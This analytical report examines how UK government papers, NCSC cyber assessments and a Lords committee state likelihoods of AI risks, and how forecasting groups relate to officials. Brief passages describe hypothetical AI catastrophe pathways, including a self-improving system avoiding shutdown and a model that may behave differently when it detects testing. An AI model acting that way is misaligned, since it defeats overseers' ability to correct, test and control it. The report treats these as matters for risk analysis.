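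The objection about missing factors is fair for some of the work GO-Science cites. One example extrapolates from the test results of successive GPT models, a method that doesn't include the effect of future laws. But a person estimating a probability can account for them. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of strict regulation, and thinks some AI product has a 10% chance of appearing by 2030 under such rules and a 50% chance otherwise. Her forecast is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50%, or 42%. This includes the effect of regulation, though any of her estimates may be wrong.

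Crowd forecasting organisers recruit widely to try to avoid narrow expertise. Cosmic Bazaar did this, but GO-Science does not mention the platform. The omission is odd because Annex A reproduces the Probability Yardstick and credits it to PHIA, which also ran Cosmic Bazaar.

Most of GO-Science's objections also apply to what it did instead. Its scenarios rest on assumptions too, and they draw on a few dozen experts. It also made forecasts in words. It said a few companies were "highly likely" (80% to 90% on the Yardstick) to go on developing the frontier models in the near future. It also said a few other firms with large research budgets, possibly including Amazon and Apple, were "likely" to enter the market within 18 months. A forecast of "likely" rests on as many assumptions as a forecast of 65%, and is harder to check.

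GO-Science could have made the stronger argument that hardly anyone in 2023 had a record of accurate long-range forecasts about AI. Superforecasters earn that title on questions that close within a year or so, and their results may be little evidence of how well they can forecast 2050. This would have been a reason for ministers to treat distant dates with caution, but not a reason for avoiding numerical forecasts on questions with early deadlines.

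### When experts expected human-level AI

GO-Science defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine's ability to match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. It reports that surveys between 2011 and 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

The sentence has no footnote, but the surveys are probably those that GO-Science lists earlier in Annex A. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published one in 2011, Vincent Müller and Bostrom another in 2014, and Ross Gruetzemacher a third in 2019. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, ran surveys in 2016 and 2022. GO-Science also lists a paper from 1973 and counts Gruetzemacher's survey twice, perhaps also because of the deadlines.

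GO-Science warns that these surveys used different questions and definitions, and that some had small samples, poor design or a biased selection of respondents. It cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had questioned the conclusions people drew from the 2022 survey. According to the discussion paper, that survey had 734 respondents, a response rate of 17%. This means that more than 3,500 of the about 4,300 people approached did not respond. If researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to respond, surveys will give dates that are too early. Two earlier surveys had response rates of 20%. Their organisers looked for this kind of bias and found no significant sign of it, though they could check only the characteristics they had measured.

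Annex A also says that people in some public surveys and on some prediction platforms expected AGI "much sooner", but it gives no dates. It cites one public survey, by the British polling company Public First, and one platform, Metaculus, where the question was when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Such a system would not have to meet GO-Science's own definition of AGI, so at least part of the gap between Metaculus and the academic surveys could have come from the question rather than greater optimism among forecasters.

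GO-Science's own experts gave dates for a first AGI from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never happen. Several people at the leading companies considered some form of AGI possible within five to ten years. GO-Science notes that this was not a representative survey. Without a count of who said what, the range shows only the most extreme opinions. Among 50 people, 47 could have said 2045 and the other three 2025, 2070 and never. The range would be the same if 24 had said 2025, one 2070 and 25 never.

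The discussion paper gave a different impression from similar evidence. It reports that in some surveys the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 above 10%. Both papers cite the 2022 survey, and their figures are consistent, since one person can believe there is a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060. But a minister might have wanted plans for human-level AI within twelve years after reading only the discussion paper, or left the matter to a successor after reading only Annex A. Each paper would have been better with both dates printed side by side.

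GO-Science doubted that AGI was a useful focus, because a model could be dangerous without matching people at everything. It was more interested in whether developers could keep improving models by making them bigger. Some of its experts thought more computing power and data would be enough, others thought progress would need new designs, and some were in between. GO-Science listed four things that could halt progress under the existing approach: a shortage of computing power, an end to the gains from scale, a shortage of good training data, or disappointing adoption. These would have made good forecasting questions. For example, GO-Science cited an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026, which was soon enough for the forecast to be checked.

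### Can ministers trust the companies' dates?

GO-Science warned that many of the experts who said AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it. A company that seems close to building a very powerful model can attract investors, as well as users whose data help improve its products. GO-Science judged it "highly likely" that such incentives influenced what people in the industry said in public and in private. The private statements presumably include what company staff had told GO-Science itself.

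The same employees could still be right despite their motive to exaggerate. They had seen models that nobody outside had seen, and GO-Science accepts that they may have been more certain about what was coming next. It also notes that independent experts, including people who had studied AGI for years, generally could not examine the models. Ministers therefore had to choose between employees who had a stake in the answer and more detached experts who had less information.

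Annex A gives no way to weigh the company experts' views against the academics'. Numerical probabilities, which GO-Science distrusted, might have helped. GO-Science could have asked everyone it consulted for probabilities on a few dated questions, such as whether a model would pass a certain test by the end of 2024. Ministers could then have discounted the company experts' later forecasts if their earlier ones had consistently overestimated progress. If the company experts had instead done better than the academics, ministers would have had a reason to listen to them despite their interests.

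### The wording on existential risk

Annex A defines an existential risk as one of human extinction or the collapse of society. GO-Science writes in the summary that, because so much is uncertain, there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), misused or inadequately controlled. It adds that many experts see this as "highly unlikely".

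The first of these sentences commits GO-Science to very little. People who put the risk at one in a million and people who put it at 90% could all agree that it can't be ruled out. The sentence gives no date, and it applies only if the AI is misaligned, misused or badly controlled, with no indication of how likely that is. It also concerns only whether AI could pose a threat, which is a weaker claim than that a catastrophe could follow. Only a proof of safety could show it to be wrong. It was still worth including in 2023, because ministers learned from it that their scientific advisers did not regard the idea as science fiction.

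The sentence about experts looks more precise because "highly unlikely" is a Yardstick phrase, which the copy of the Yardstick in Annex A defines as a 10% to 20% chance. On that reading, the sceptics believe there is at least a 10% chance of extinction or collapse. They almost certainly meant a much smaller one. In the body of the paper, GO-Science describes the same view as "very low likelihood", which is not a Yardstick phrase, and adds that these experts see few plausible ways for the catastrophe to happen. The nearest Yardstick phrase would have been "remote chance", meaning up to about 5%.

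GO-Science prints the Yardstick near the end of the paper without saying which of the paper's phrases follow it. Elsewhere in Annex A, it uses "likely", "highly likely" and "almost certain" in ways that fit the scale, so a reader has good reason to apply the scale here too. But GO-Science may have been passing on the experts' opinion in everyday English. The official phrase, "remote chance", might have been misunderstood too, since the Dutch analysts in Dhami's experiment typically took it to mean 30%. "Well below 1%" would have been clear, if that is what the experts thought, but GO-Science would have had to ask them for a number.

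GO-Science describes how AI could cause a catastrophe. A model would need to control something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and overcome people's attempts to stop it. This could happen if a self-improving system pursued a harmful goal and avoided being switched off. It could also happen if one company's model failed while running several vital systems, or if people handed over so much to AI that they could no longer manage without it. GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely any of these steps are.

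The discussion paper reverses the order, reporting first that many experts think the likelihood of losing control of AI is very low, and then that many others consider it "a real possibility" whose results could be permanent and catastrophic. It supports the second view with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and more than 100 professors. "Real possibility" is easy to mistake for the Yardstick's "realistic possibility", which means 40% to just under 50%. Annex A uses the phrase "many experts" only for the sceptics, whereas the discussion paper uses it for both sides, so a reader could find Annex A reassuring and the discussion paper alarming.

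The discussion paper concludes that the risks need more research "regardless of likelihood". This is nearly right for cheap measures. Suppose a £100 million research programme would reduce the chance of a £10 trillion catastrophe by a hundredth of its current level. The programme is worth its cost if the current chance is above 0.1%. If a law had the same effect but cost the economy £10 billion, the chance would have to be above 10%. Under these invented figures, ministers should pass the law if "highly unlikely" has its official meaning, but reject it if the experts meant 1%. The papers' vagueness barely weakened the case for research, but it would have been a serious problem for anyone considering stronger measures.

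Some critics thought the whole discussion was a distraction. Both papers cite a 2023 article in which the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged people to concentrate on the harm AI was already doing. GO-Science partly agreed. It wrote that neglecting clear, near-term risks in favour of unpredictable ones would be inefficient, and that work on present harms, such as fraud and biased decisions, would help prepare for some of the later ones. This argument is weakest for loss of control, because a system for catching deepfake fraud would do little to stop a model that resists being switched off. The discussion paper only acknowledged that some experts thought the risks were overstated, and explained that it deliberately focused on the evidence for them.

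### How 32 futures became five

GO-Science responded to so much disagreement by writing scenarios. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the longer account GO-Science had promised, explains the method. The team began with 27 important but uncertain factors in the future of AI, such as whether models would be open source and how much conflict the world would see. It grouped them under five critical uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each.

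| Critical uncertainty | One extreme in 2030 | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI has improved gradually and still needs human oversight | An early AGI sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Large technology companies control most AI | Start-ups and open-source developers have it too |
| Safety | Safety measures keep up with AI | AI runs some critical systems before anyone has fully tested it |
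| Level and distribution of use | AI is part of daily life and the public likes it | People use AI less and are hostile to it |
| Geopolitical context | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge |

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations. To reduce the number, the team checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties for any that could not sensibly occur together. If the team had decided, for example, that an early AGI could not exist in a world where people made little use of AI, it would have eliminated eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can turn out in 2³ ways.

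This process left 13 of the 32 combinations. Ruling out just four suitably chosen pairs is enough to do that, so a few judgements about what is plausible could have eliminated more than half of the possible futures. The methods chapter does not list the pairs that the team ruled out, so outsiders cannot check whether the team discarded a future that now looks likely.

Experts then voted on the 13 scenarios, and GO-Science kept five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The vote was not a forecast, because an expert might well have chosen a scenario that would be a hard test for a policy over one she thought more likely. GO-Science calls a scenario plausible if the experts generally felt that it could happen, which is only slightly stricter than being unable to rule it out.

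GO-Science admits that the paired extremes are unrealistically simple. Each extreme also combines things that can occur separately. The extreme of high use, for instance, includes a public that feels positive about AI, so a country where everyone has to use AI at work and resents it fits neither extreme. When the team wrote the full stories, it used further expert advice to restore some of this complexity.

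### The five scenarios

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers in the late 2020s combine several AI systems into agents that can plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves. Some users cause accidents and others attack public services. By 2030, intelligence services are becoming aware of terrorists trying to make biological weapons with the new tools. Scientists also use the tools to make a series of rapid discoveries.

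In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", large technology companies keep control of AI systems that are good at particular jobs. Firms in sectors such as accounting, IT and transport use these systems to replace staff. The systems mostly work as their operators expect, but unemployment and poverty rise and the public turns against AI.

In the AI "Wild West" scenario, many companies, open-source developers and authoritarian states run moderately capable AI. Criminals use it for fraud on a huge scale, often by imitating people's voices and faces, and the authorities cannot keep up. New digital businesses replace some of the jobs lost to automation.

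"Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" begins when a large company launches a system it calls an AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The economy starts to grow faster, and most people are happy to use AI assistants. But testers cannot tell whether the system behaves differently when it detects a test, and some researchers fear that it could improve itself beyond anyone's control.

In the AI Disappoints scenario, models still make factual errors in 2030 and struggle with tasks with several steps. Investors move their money to fusion power and quantum computing. Some criminals still misuse AI, but most people are indifferent to the technology.

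### What the scenarios left out

GO-Science gave each scenario a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. A high score means more capable AI, more open access, greater safety, wider use or more cooperation between countries.

| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
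| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Safety is poor in both scenarios with open access and good in all three where a few companies control AI. An official who used the set to test a policy on open-source models would find them dangerous every time, but could not tell whether the danger came from openness or from weak safety measures, because the two always occur together. The official also could not test what happens when a few large companies control powerful AI and are careless with it, which was a plausible worry in 2023.

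No scenario scores above 3 for international cooperation. GO-Science nevertheless lists stronger international collaboration among its "low regret" policies, meaning those that should help whatever happens, because it says problems in the scenarios are harder to manage without global action. The scenarios are weak evidence for cooperation, though it may well be a good idea. They show countries struggling without it but never show them seriously trying it. Because the summit's purpose was international agreement, it would have been useful to include a scenario in which governments cooperated closely and still had trouble with AI.

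GO-Science deliberately left any largely benign future out of its five scenarios. Most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, and it wanted policy makers to come up with that action themselves. It therefore wrote all five as if the UK government would introduce no new policies before 2030, while acknowledging that this was implausible. Officials could stress-test a proposed policy against each scenario. They could also choose the future they wanted and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, which GO-Science calls backcasting.

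The scenarios are less suited to finding out what people think of AI in general. GO-Science commissioned a research company, Thinks, to discuss them with members of the public, who put safety ahead of more capable AI and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. The participants had just considered five futures chosen for the problems they posed, so their answers may not reflect what the British public believes. GO-Science itself said the exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been.

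GO-Science expected the real future to contain elements of all five scenarios, and the set leaves out many of the 32 combinations. The scenarios therefore can't be given a 20% chance each, because probabilities add up to 100% only if exactly one of the outcomes must happen. A minister could reasonably have asked how likely AI was to disappoint by 2030, but anyone answering with a probability would first have had to define "disappoint".

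GO-Science said in October 2023 that the longer report would appear "shortly". The report's cover is dated January 2024, but the government did not add it to the publication page until 28 April 2025. Departments may have had copies before then. GO-Science had warned that parts of the scenarios could soon be out of date, and it published a new set in June 2026.

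## How do British intelligence and cyber assessments state the likelihood of AI threats?

While GO-Science looked ahead to 2030 for the Bletchley summit, other officials assessed the next year or two. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023, uses Yardstick phrases throughout. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the same phrases in assessments of AI and cyber attacks in January 2024 and May 2025, and made further judgements in 2026. Most of the events in these judgements are described too vaguely for anyone to say for certain whether they happened, although the phrases make the judgements look precise.

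### Three assessments in one vocabulary

Annex B covers generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images and other content, but excludes military uses. The government says the security effects were hard to assess because progress was fast, the models could do many things, and experts disagreed about how to measure them. It therefore looked no further than 2025.

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covers the two years from 24 January 2024. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025. Both cover hackers' use of AI to break into computer systems, and the later one also covers attacks on AI systems. The table gives the main judgements, with ranges from the copy of the Yardstick in Annex B.

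| Assessment | Judgement | Phrase | Range | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | Developers will release larger and better language models | Almost certainly | 95–100% | To 2025 |
| UK government, 2023 | Criminals' use of AI will make fraud, ransomware and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 80–90% | To 2025 |
| UK government, 2023 | AI will speed up work on technologies such as quantum computing | Realistic possibility | 40–50% | To 2025 |
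| UK government, 2023 | AI will fully automate computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% | By 2025 |
| UK government, 2023 | Open-source models will overtake the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% | By 2025 |
| NCSC, 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks | Almost certainly | 95–100% | Two years |
| NCSC, 2024 | Only expert, well-resourced attackers will make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | 80–90% | To 2025 |
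| NCSC, 2024 | Easier access for novice hackers will add to the global ransomware threat | Likely | 55–75% | Two years |
| NCSC, 2025 | AI will make parts of an intrusion more effective, so attacks will become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly | 95–100% | To 2027 |
| NCSC, 2025 | More states and other groups will gain AI tools for intrusion | Highly likely | 80–90% | To 2027 |
| NCSC, 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40–50% | By 2027 |
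| NCSC, 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% | To 2027 |
| NCSC, 2025 | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | 0–5% | By 2027 |

The NCSC based its assessments on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, and the government gives a similar list for Annex B. None of the three documents links its judgements to specific evidence or rates the analysts' confidence. Readers therefore can't tell whether "unlikely" for automated hacking came from intelligence on criminal groups or from a conversation with a few engineers. Secrecy explains why the evidence is missing, but the analysts could have rated their confidence without revealing anything about a source.

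Five of the six key judgements in the May 2025 assessment contain "almost certainly". They mostly describe things already under way, such as AI helping hackers. A minister would have learned more from the judgement that fully automated attacks were unlikely, because informed people could disagree about it, but the NCSC left it out of the key judgements.

That judgement also resembles one from October 2023, when the government thought AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025. The NCSC's judgement has a later deadline and covers only advanced attacks, so readers cannot tell from the repeated "unlikely" whether analysts had become more worried. Two "unlikely" judgements in a row can also amount to about an even chance. If an event has a 30% chance of happening in one period and, failing that, a 30% chance in the next, the chance that it happens in one of them is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

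In January 2024 the NCSC also graded how much AI would help three groups of attackers. It used four grades, "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", which it did not define. For phishing and similar deception, it gave novices the top grade, "from low base", and the most capable states plain "uplift". If AI raised a novice's success rate from 1% to 2% and a state's from 40% to 50%, the novice's rate would double, but the state would gain ten extra successes per hundred attempts, compared with the novice's one. A reader deciding which attacker to defend against would need success rates like these more than the grades.

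### Where the phrases run out

Annex B does not state how likely some of the gravest threats are. The government wrote that generative AI "can be used" to assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and "could" make other barriers to making such weapons fall faster. The nearest Yardstick judgement is that terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains will "almost certainly" remain an impediment to using AI for sophisticated attacks, which could mean anything from stopping nearly every plot to delaying a few.

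The government also judged that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using AI to create novel malware (malicious software) than in using it for crimes such as fraud. This wording leaves the size of the difference open. If the chance of success were 85% for fraud, it could be either 80% or 2% for malware.

Annex B also states that unanticipated risks will "almost certainly" emerge, and in 2025 the NCSC called technical surprise "likely". An unexpectedly capable model would probably make attacks more frequent, as the NCSC already expected, but it would also make fully automated attacks more likely. Readers therefore had reason to trust the "unlikely" judgements less than the "almost certain" ones.

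The NCSC's January 2024 judgements also assume no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, which it defines as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. The NCSC said this assumption needed regular review because a breakthrough could help attackers write malware and exploit unknown flaws in software. If a breakthrough happened, the judgements would no longer apply, but they would not have been proved wrong. The NCSC did not estimate the chance of a breakthrough, and the assessment contains almost nothing else about a sudden leap in AI.

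### How judgements change in the retelling

The wording sometimes changed even within a single document. The summary of Annex B states that AI will almost certainly enable less skilled attackers to carry out attacks that used to be beyond them. The body states that AI will almost certainly continue to lower the barriers for people trying to do so, which could be true even if they all failed.

The NCSC's press releases changed the likelihoods too. In January 2024, the NCSC announced that AI was "expected" to increase the ransomware threat, whereas its analysts had written "likely", which allows up to a 45% chance that it would not. In the May 2025 assessment, they wrote that "there is a risk" of AI developers putting release schedules before security, without giving a probability. The NCSC press release changed this to a judgement that developers would "almost certainly" put speed first, which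 means a likelihood of at least 95%.

Pat McFadden, then the Cabinet Office minister, presented the 2025 assessment at the NCSC's annual conference. According to Tech Monitor, he said that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment" and that AI was "going to" make attacks more frequent and intense. That is a fair simplification of a judgement with a likelihood of 95% or more. Tech Monitor understated the likelihood that AI tools would help attackers exploit known flaws, reporting "likely" where the NCSC had written "almost certainly".

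Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, made a more serious change. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* quotes him as seeing a "realistic possibility" that AI would make critical systems more vulnerable "within the next two or three years". The analysts had written "by 2027", and their judgement applied only if defences lagged or stayed the same.

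Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that defences lag, and that critical systems have a 45% chance of becoming more vulnerable if defences lag and a 10% chance if they keep up. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 10%, or 31%, which is "unlikely" on the Yardstick. In this example, dropping the condition would make a correct judgement incorrect, even though Chichester repeated the official phrase exactly.

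### The newer judgements of 2026

In June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive gave the annual security lecture at RUSI, a defence and security research institute in London. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC judged that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, such as hospitals and power stations.

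The NCSC made a more specific judgement in its annual review, *State of the Cyber Nation*, on 3 November. According to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*, the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on this infrastructure between then and 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays. The NCSC also thought Russia and China "highly likely" to use AI more routinely in cyber operations by 2028.

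Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* also gives "highly likely" for the ransomware judgement. But techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, gives only "likely". On the Yardstick, "highly likely" means 80% to 90% and "likely" means 55% to 75%. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also said at the launch that there was "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, but the Yardstick does not include that phrase.

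### How to make a judgement scorable

The ransomware judgement is easier to score than most of the earlier ones because it describes something that either happens or doesn't. It still needs a more precisely defined event, a threshold and a clear deadline.

"AI-powered malware" could mean malicious code that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. Investigators often couldn't identify this kind, since the finished code doesn't necessarily show who or what wrote it. The term could also mean malware that queries an AI model while it runs, perhaps to rewrite itself and avoid detection. This second kind is probably rarer, but it should leave more evidence.

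How severe an incident must be to count matters just as much. A hospital's software might block malware before it locks any files, or the malware might force the hospital to cancel operations for a week. Both could count as an attack on critical infrastructure, and the first is surely more common.

The deadline "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of 2028, which are about 14 and 26 months after publication. The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* takes it to mean before 2028. If the analysts meant an 85% chance over 26 months, with the same risk each month, the chance over 14 months would be 1 − 0.15^(14/26), or 64%, which is "likely" rather than "highly likely". The phrase "by 2025" in Annex B is ambiguous in the same way.

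Someone also has to decide whether the event happened. Victims may keep attacks quiet, and the NCSC may know things it can't publish. A question that outsiders could settle might read as follows:

*Before 1 January 2029, will the NCSC publicly confirm that ransomware which used an AI model while running disrupted a service in British critical national infrastructure for at least 24 hours?*

If such an attack had an 85% chance of happening but the NCSC would confirm only half of such attacks, a forecaster's answer would be about 43% rather than 85%.

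### Why analysts leave out the details

None of the three assessments explains why it lacks thresholds, but part of the reason is that AI models are hard to compare. The government acknowledged in Annex B that experts had no agreed way to do so, and a threshold based on a test that many experts rejected would have settled few disagreements.

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would increase the volume of cyber attacks, which is harder to check because it is a claim about cause. The NCSC counts reports of attacks (1,831 in its latest year, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK), so it could have forecast a number. But reports can rise for reasons other than AI, such as victims becoming more willing to come forward or ransomware paying better. They can also fall while AI is helping attackers, if it helps defenders more. To check the judgement as written, someone would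 have to estimate how many attacks there would have been without AI.

The NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber attacks "will indicate" that attackers have harnessed AI. By that test, any such increase would count as evidence that the forecast was correct, whatever its cause.

The NCSC's readers may not mind the vagueness. The NCSC writes to inform policy and improve security, and a hospital's IT manager needs to know which defences to strengthen more than whether a specific event will happen by a given date. The warning that AI will help attackers exploit known flaws sooner is a good reason to install security updates quickly, even without a figure. Precise thresholds might also reveal secret intelligence. And some analysts, like the Canadians who disliked numbers, may prefer judgements that nobody can score.

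These reasons don't cover every case. In May 2025 the NCSC said that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. That time can already be measured, so the NCSC could have named a data source and given a probability that the typical gap would be under two days by the end of 2027. IT managers would have had the same advice and a better idea of how fast they needed to work.

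### AI in the national risk documents

The National Risk Register is the government's public list of acute risks, meaning events serious enough to need an emergency response. It gives likelihoods in numerical bands, which in the 2023 edition were below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. The lowest three would all be a "remote chance" on the Yardstick. The Register's scale is much better suited to rare disasters because it separates a risk of one in a thousand from one of one in thirty.

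That edition classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that can gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life, and gave it no score. The Register does score cyber attacks, so an AI-assisted attack on a power station could fall under a risk with a published likelihood.

The government now covers such problems separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which includes "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" among its 26 risks. The Cabinet Office and GO-Science developed the method, and McFadden wrote the foreword two months after presenting the NCSC's likelihoods. The government says probabilistic assessment works less well for chronic risks because they are systemic and long-lasting. Its analysts therefore reviewed the evidence, explored possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another.

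The explanation is sound for the risk as named, because AI is already having impacts and a 100% probability of "impacts" is uninformative. But the heading covers many events that could be given probabilities, such as an AI failure that halts a national payment system within five years. The government could have kept its account of the whole problem and added likelihoods for a few of these events.

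Instead, it suggests an exercise for organisations in which a group chooses several chronic risks and imagines how they might combine. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, attacks increase, and firms can't find enough skilled staff to defend themselves. The group then traces the consequences over up to 20 years and picks its three most important responses.

Under the instructions, the group keeps the most challenging scenario and drops the least challenging. That should expose weaknesses in a plan, but it is a poor way to divide a budget. A hospital that can afford either better backups or more security staff has to consider which kind of attack is more likely, and the exercise doesn't help with that. Participants will probably rely on private guesses, which nobody will write down or check.

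### The Lords put dates on catastrophe

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee thought a catastrophe causing thousands of British deaths and tens of billions of pounds of damage was not likely within three years, though it could not rule one out. It thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within a decade.

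The committee's wording improved on GO-Science's statement about existential risk four months earlier, which gave no date. Peers separated catastrophe from existential risk and gave a period for each. A minister could tell that the committee saw little reason to expect the worst outcomes before the next election, and could check in 2027 whether the three-year judgements had held.

The committee's wording still fits the Yardstick poorly. "Not likely" is not a Yardstick phrase, and "highly likely" causes the same problem as GO-Science's "highly unlikely". On the Yardstick, saying that an existential risk is "highly likely" not to materialise within ten years would mean the committee saw a 10% to 20% chance that it would. The peers were trying to calm such fears, so they surely did not intend this. "Almost certain" would leave a chance of up to 5% in the first three years. The two figures are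 consistent, because a 5% chance over three years grows to about 16% over ten if the yearly risk stays the same.

The committee also wanted what was then the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how AI could lead to catastrophe and what the warning signs would be. Such signs would make good forecasting questions because an official could check within a year or two whether one had appeared, long before anyone could score a judgement about the next decade.

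## What have independent forecasting groups told the government about AI?

Several organisations outside government specialise in writing and answering forecasting questions, including questions about AI, and some say they have worked with British officials. There is no known published example of one giving a British minister a probability about AI. The government has confirmed only two minor connections, a citation and a credit to an expert adviser. The best-documented contact is INFER's joint project with Cosmic Bazaar.

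### What the government confirms

In the acknowledgements to its June 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) thanks Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks. He was one of 16 outside experts who reviewed the work or advised on what AI might be like in 2030. The scenarios included no probabilities for them to check, because GO-Science had ruled likelihoods out of scope. Reviewers' comments led GO-Science to separate AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, but it does not say who suggested this.

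GO-Science also cites an OECD paper on possible AI trajectories to 2030, whose lead author is Hobbs. GO-Science had also thanked him in 2023, when he was a consultant to the OECD's foresight unit, so the connection may be due more to him than to the think tank.

Metaculus has a weaker link to the government. GO-Science cited one of its questions in the UK government's 2023 paper on future risks, but the question was public, and there is no sign that Metaculus briefed officials about it or worked for them.

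Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 acknowledgements name a specialist forecasting organisation, but outside forecasts may have informed the papers without formal credit. Officials from 18 public bodies contributed anonymously to the 2023 paper, for example, and any of them could have used such forecasts. The 2026 reference list has eleven entries under the name of Epoch AI, a research group that measures and extrapolates trends in AI, and none from Metaculus or any other organisation that mainly collects probabilities. GO-Science evidently used outsiders' work on the future of AI but preferred measured trends to crowd forecasts.

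### What the groups claim

The Forecasting Research Institute is an American organisation that assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters, and its chief scientist is now Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, according to its *About FRI*. The institute says it has given presentations to DSIT, is still in contact with the department, and has informed research at British government agencies. It has not disclosed what it told DSIT or what officials did with the information, and says confidentiality prevents it from sharing many details of such work.

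The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation based in London, may have had a closer relationship with the department. Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre*, a machine-generated reference page, lists DSIT among the centre's clients, citing the centre's website. This second-hand claim does not specify whether the work was about AI.

The UK government is not known to have commissioned AI work or received an AI briefing from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, or from Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong tournament record.

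| Group | Reported contact with a UK body on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | A member advised on or reviewed GO-Science's 2026 scenarios | Confirmed by the government |
| Metaculus | GO-Science cited one of its questions in 2023 | Citation confirmed; no contact found |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Presentations to DSIT | Stated by the group alone |
| Swift Centre | DSIT listed as a client, subject unknown | Second-hand claim; no government confirmation found |
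| Good Judgment | None | Not found |
| Samotsvety | None | Not found |

Failing to find a record is weak evidence that nothing happened. If a forecaster gave a free talk to a few civil servants, the talk would not appear in the government's published contracts or its lists of ministers' meetings.

### From a worry to a briefing

A minister's worry is usually too broad to forecast. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) shows one way to break it down. The institute, an American think tank, worked with Metaculus on the project, which covered competition between the United States and China. The think tank imagined worst-case scenarios and worked out which trends would have to converge to produce them. It and Metaculus then wrote questions about each trend, and specialists in nuclear weapons and policy advised the forecasters. A British department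 could do the same with one of GO-Science's scenarios.

Some risks are hard to define precisely enough to forecast. In one study, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to ask about existential catastrophe, including a dystopia from which humanity never recovers, but could not find a satisfactory test for such a dystopia. It asked instead about extinction or a collapse in which, for example, the population stays below one million for at least a million years. The sceptics in the study gave this a median chance of 0.12% before 2100. When the institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, their median was 1%. A minister told only that sceptics put the risk of "catastrophe" at 1%, or at 0.12%, would not know how much the figure depended on the definition.

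Once the questions are ready, the group has to choose who answers them. The Swift Centre's *Our Services* recommends combining its best forecasters with experts nominated by the client, an approach it calls "the gold standard of forecasting". The experts know the subject, and the forecasters have practice at turning knowledge into probabilities. But a department might nominate the officials who designed the policy in question, who would have reason to expect it to work. It would be safer to collect everyone's forecast privately before the discussion, and to show the client both the experts' forecasts and the forecasters'.

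The centre also provides the forecasters' reasons and talks clients through the results, since a figure such as 58% can be hard to interpret by itself. If the forecasters agree on 58% because they all expect a particular company to release a model by the summer, officials will know to revise the forecast if the release is late.

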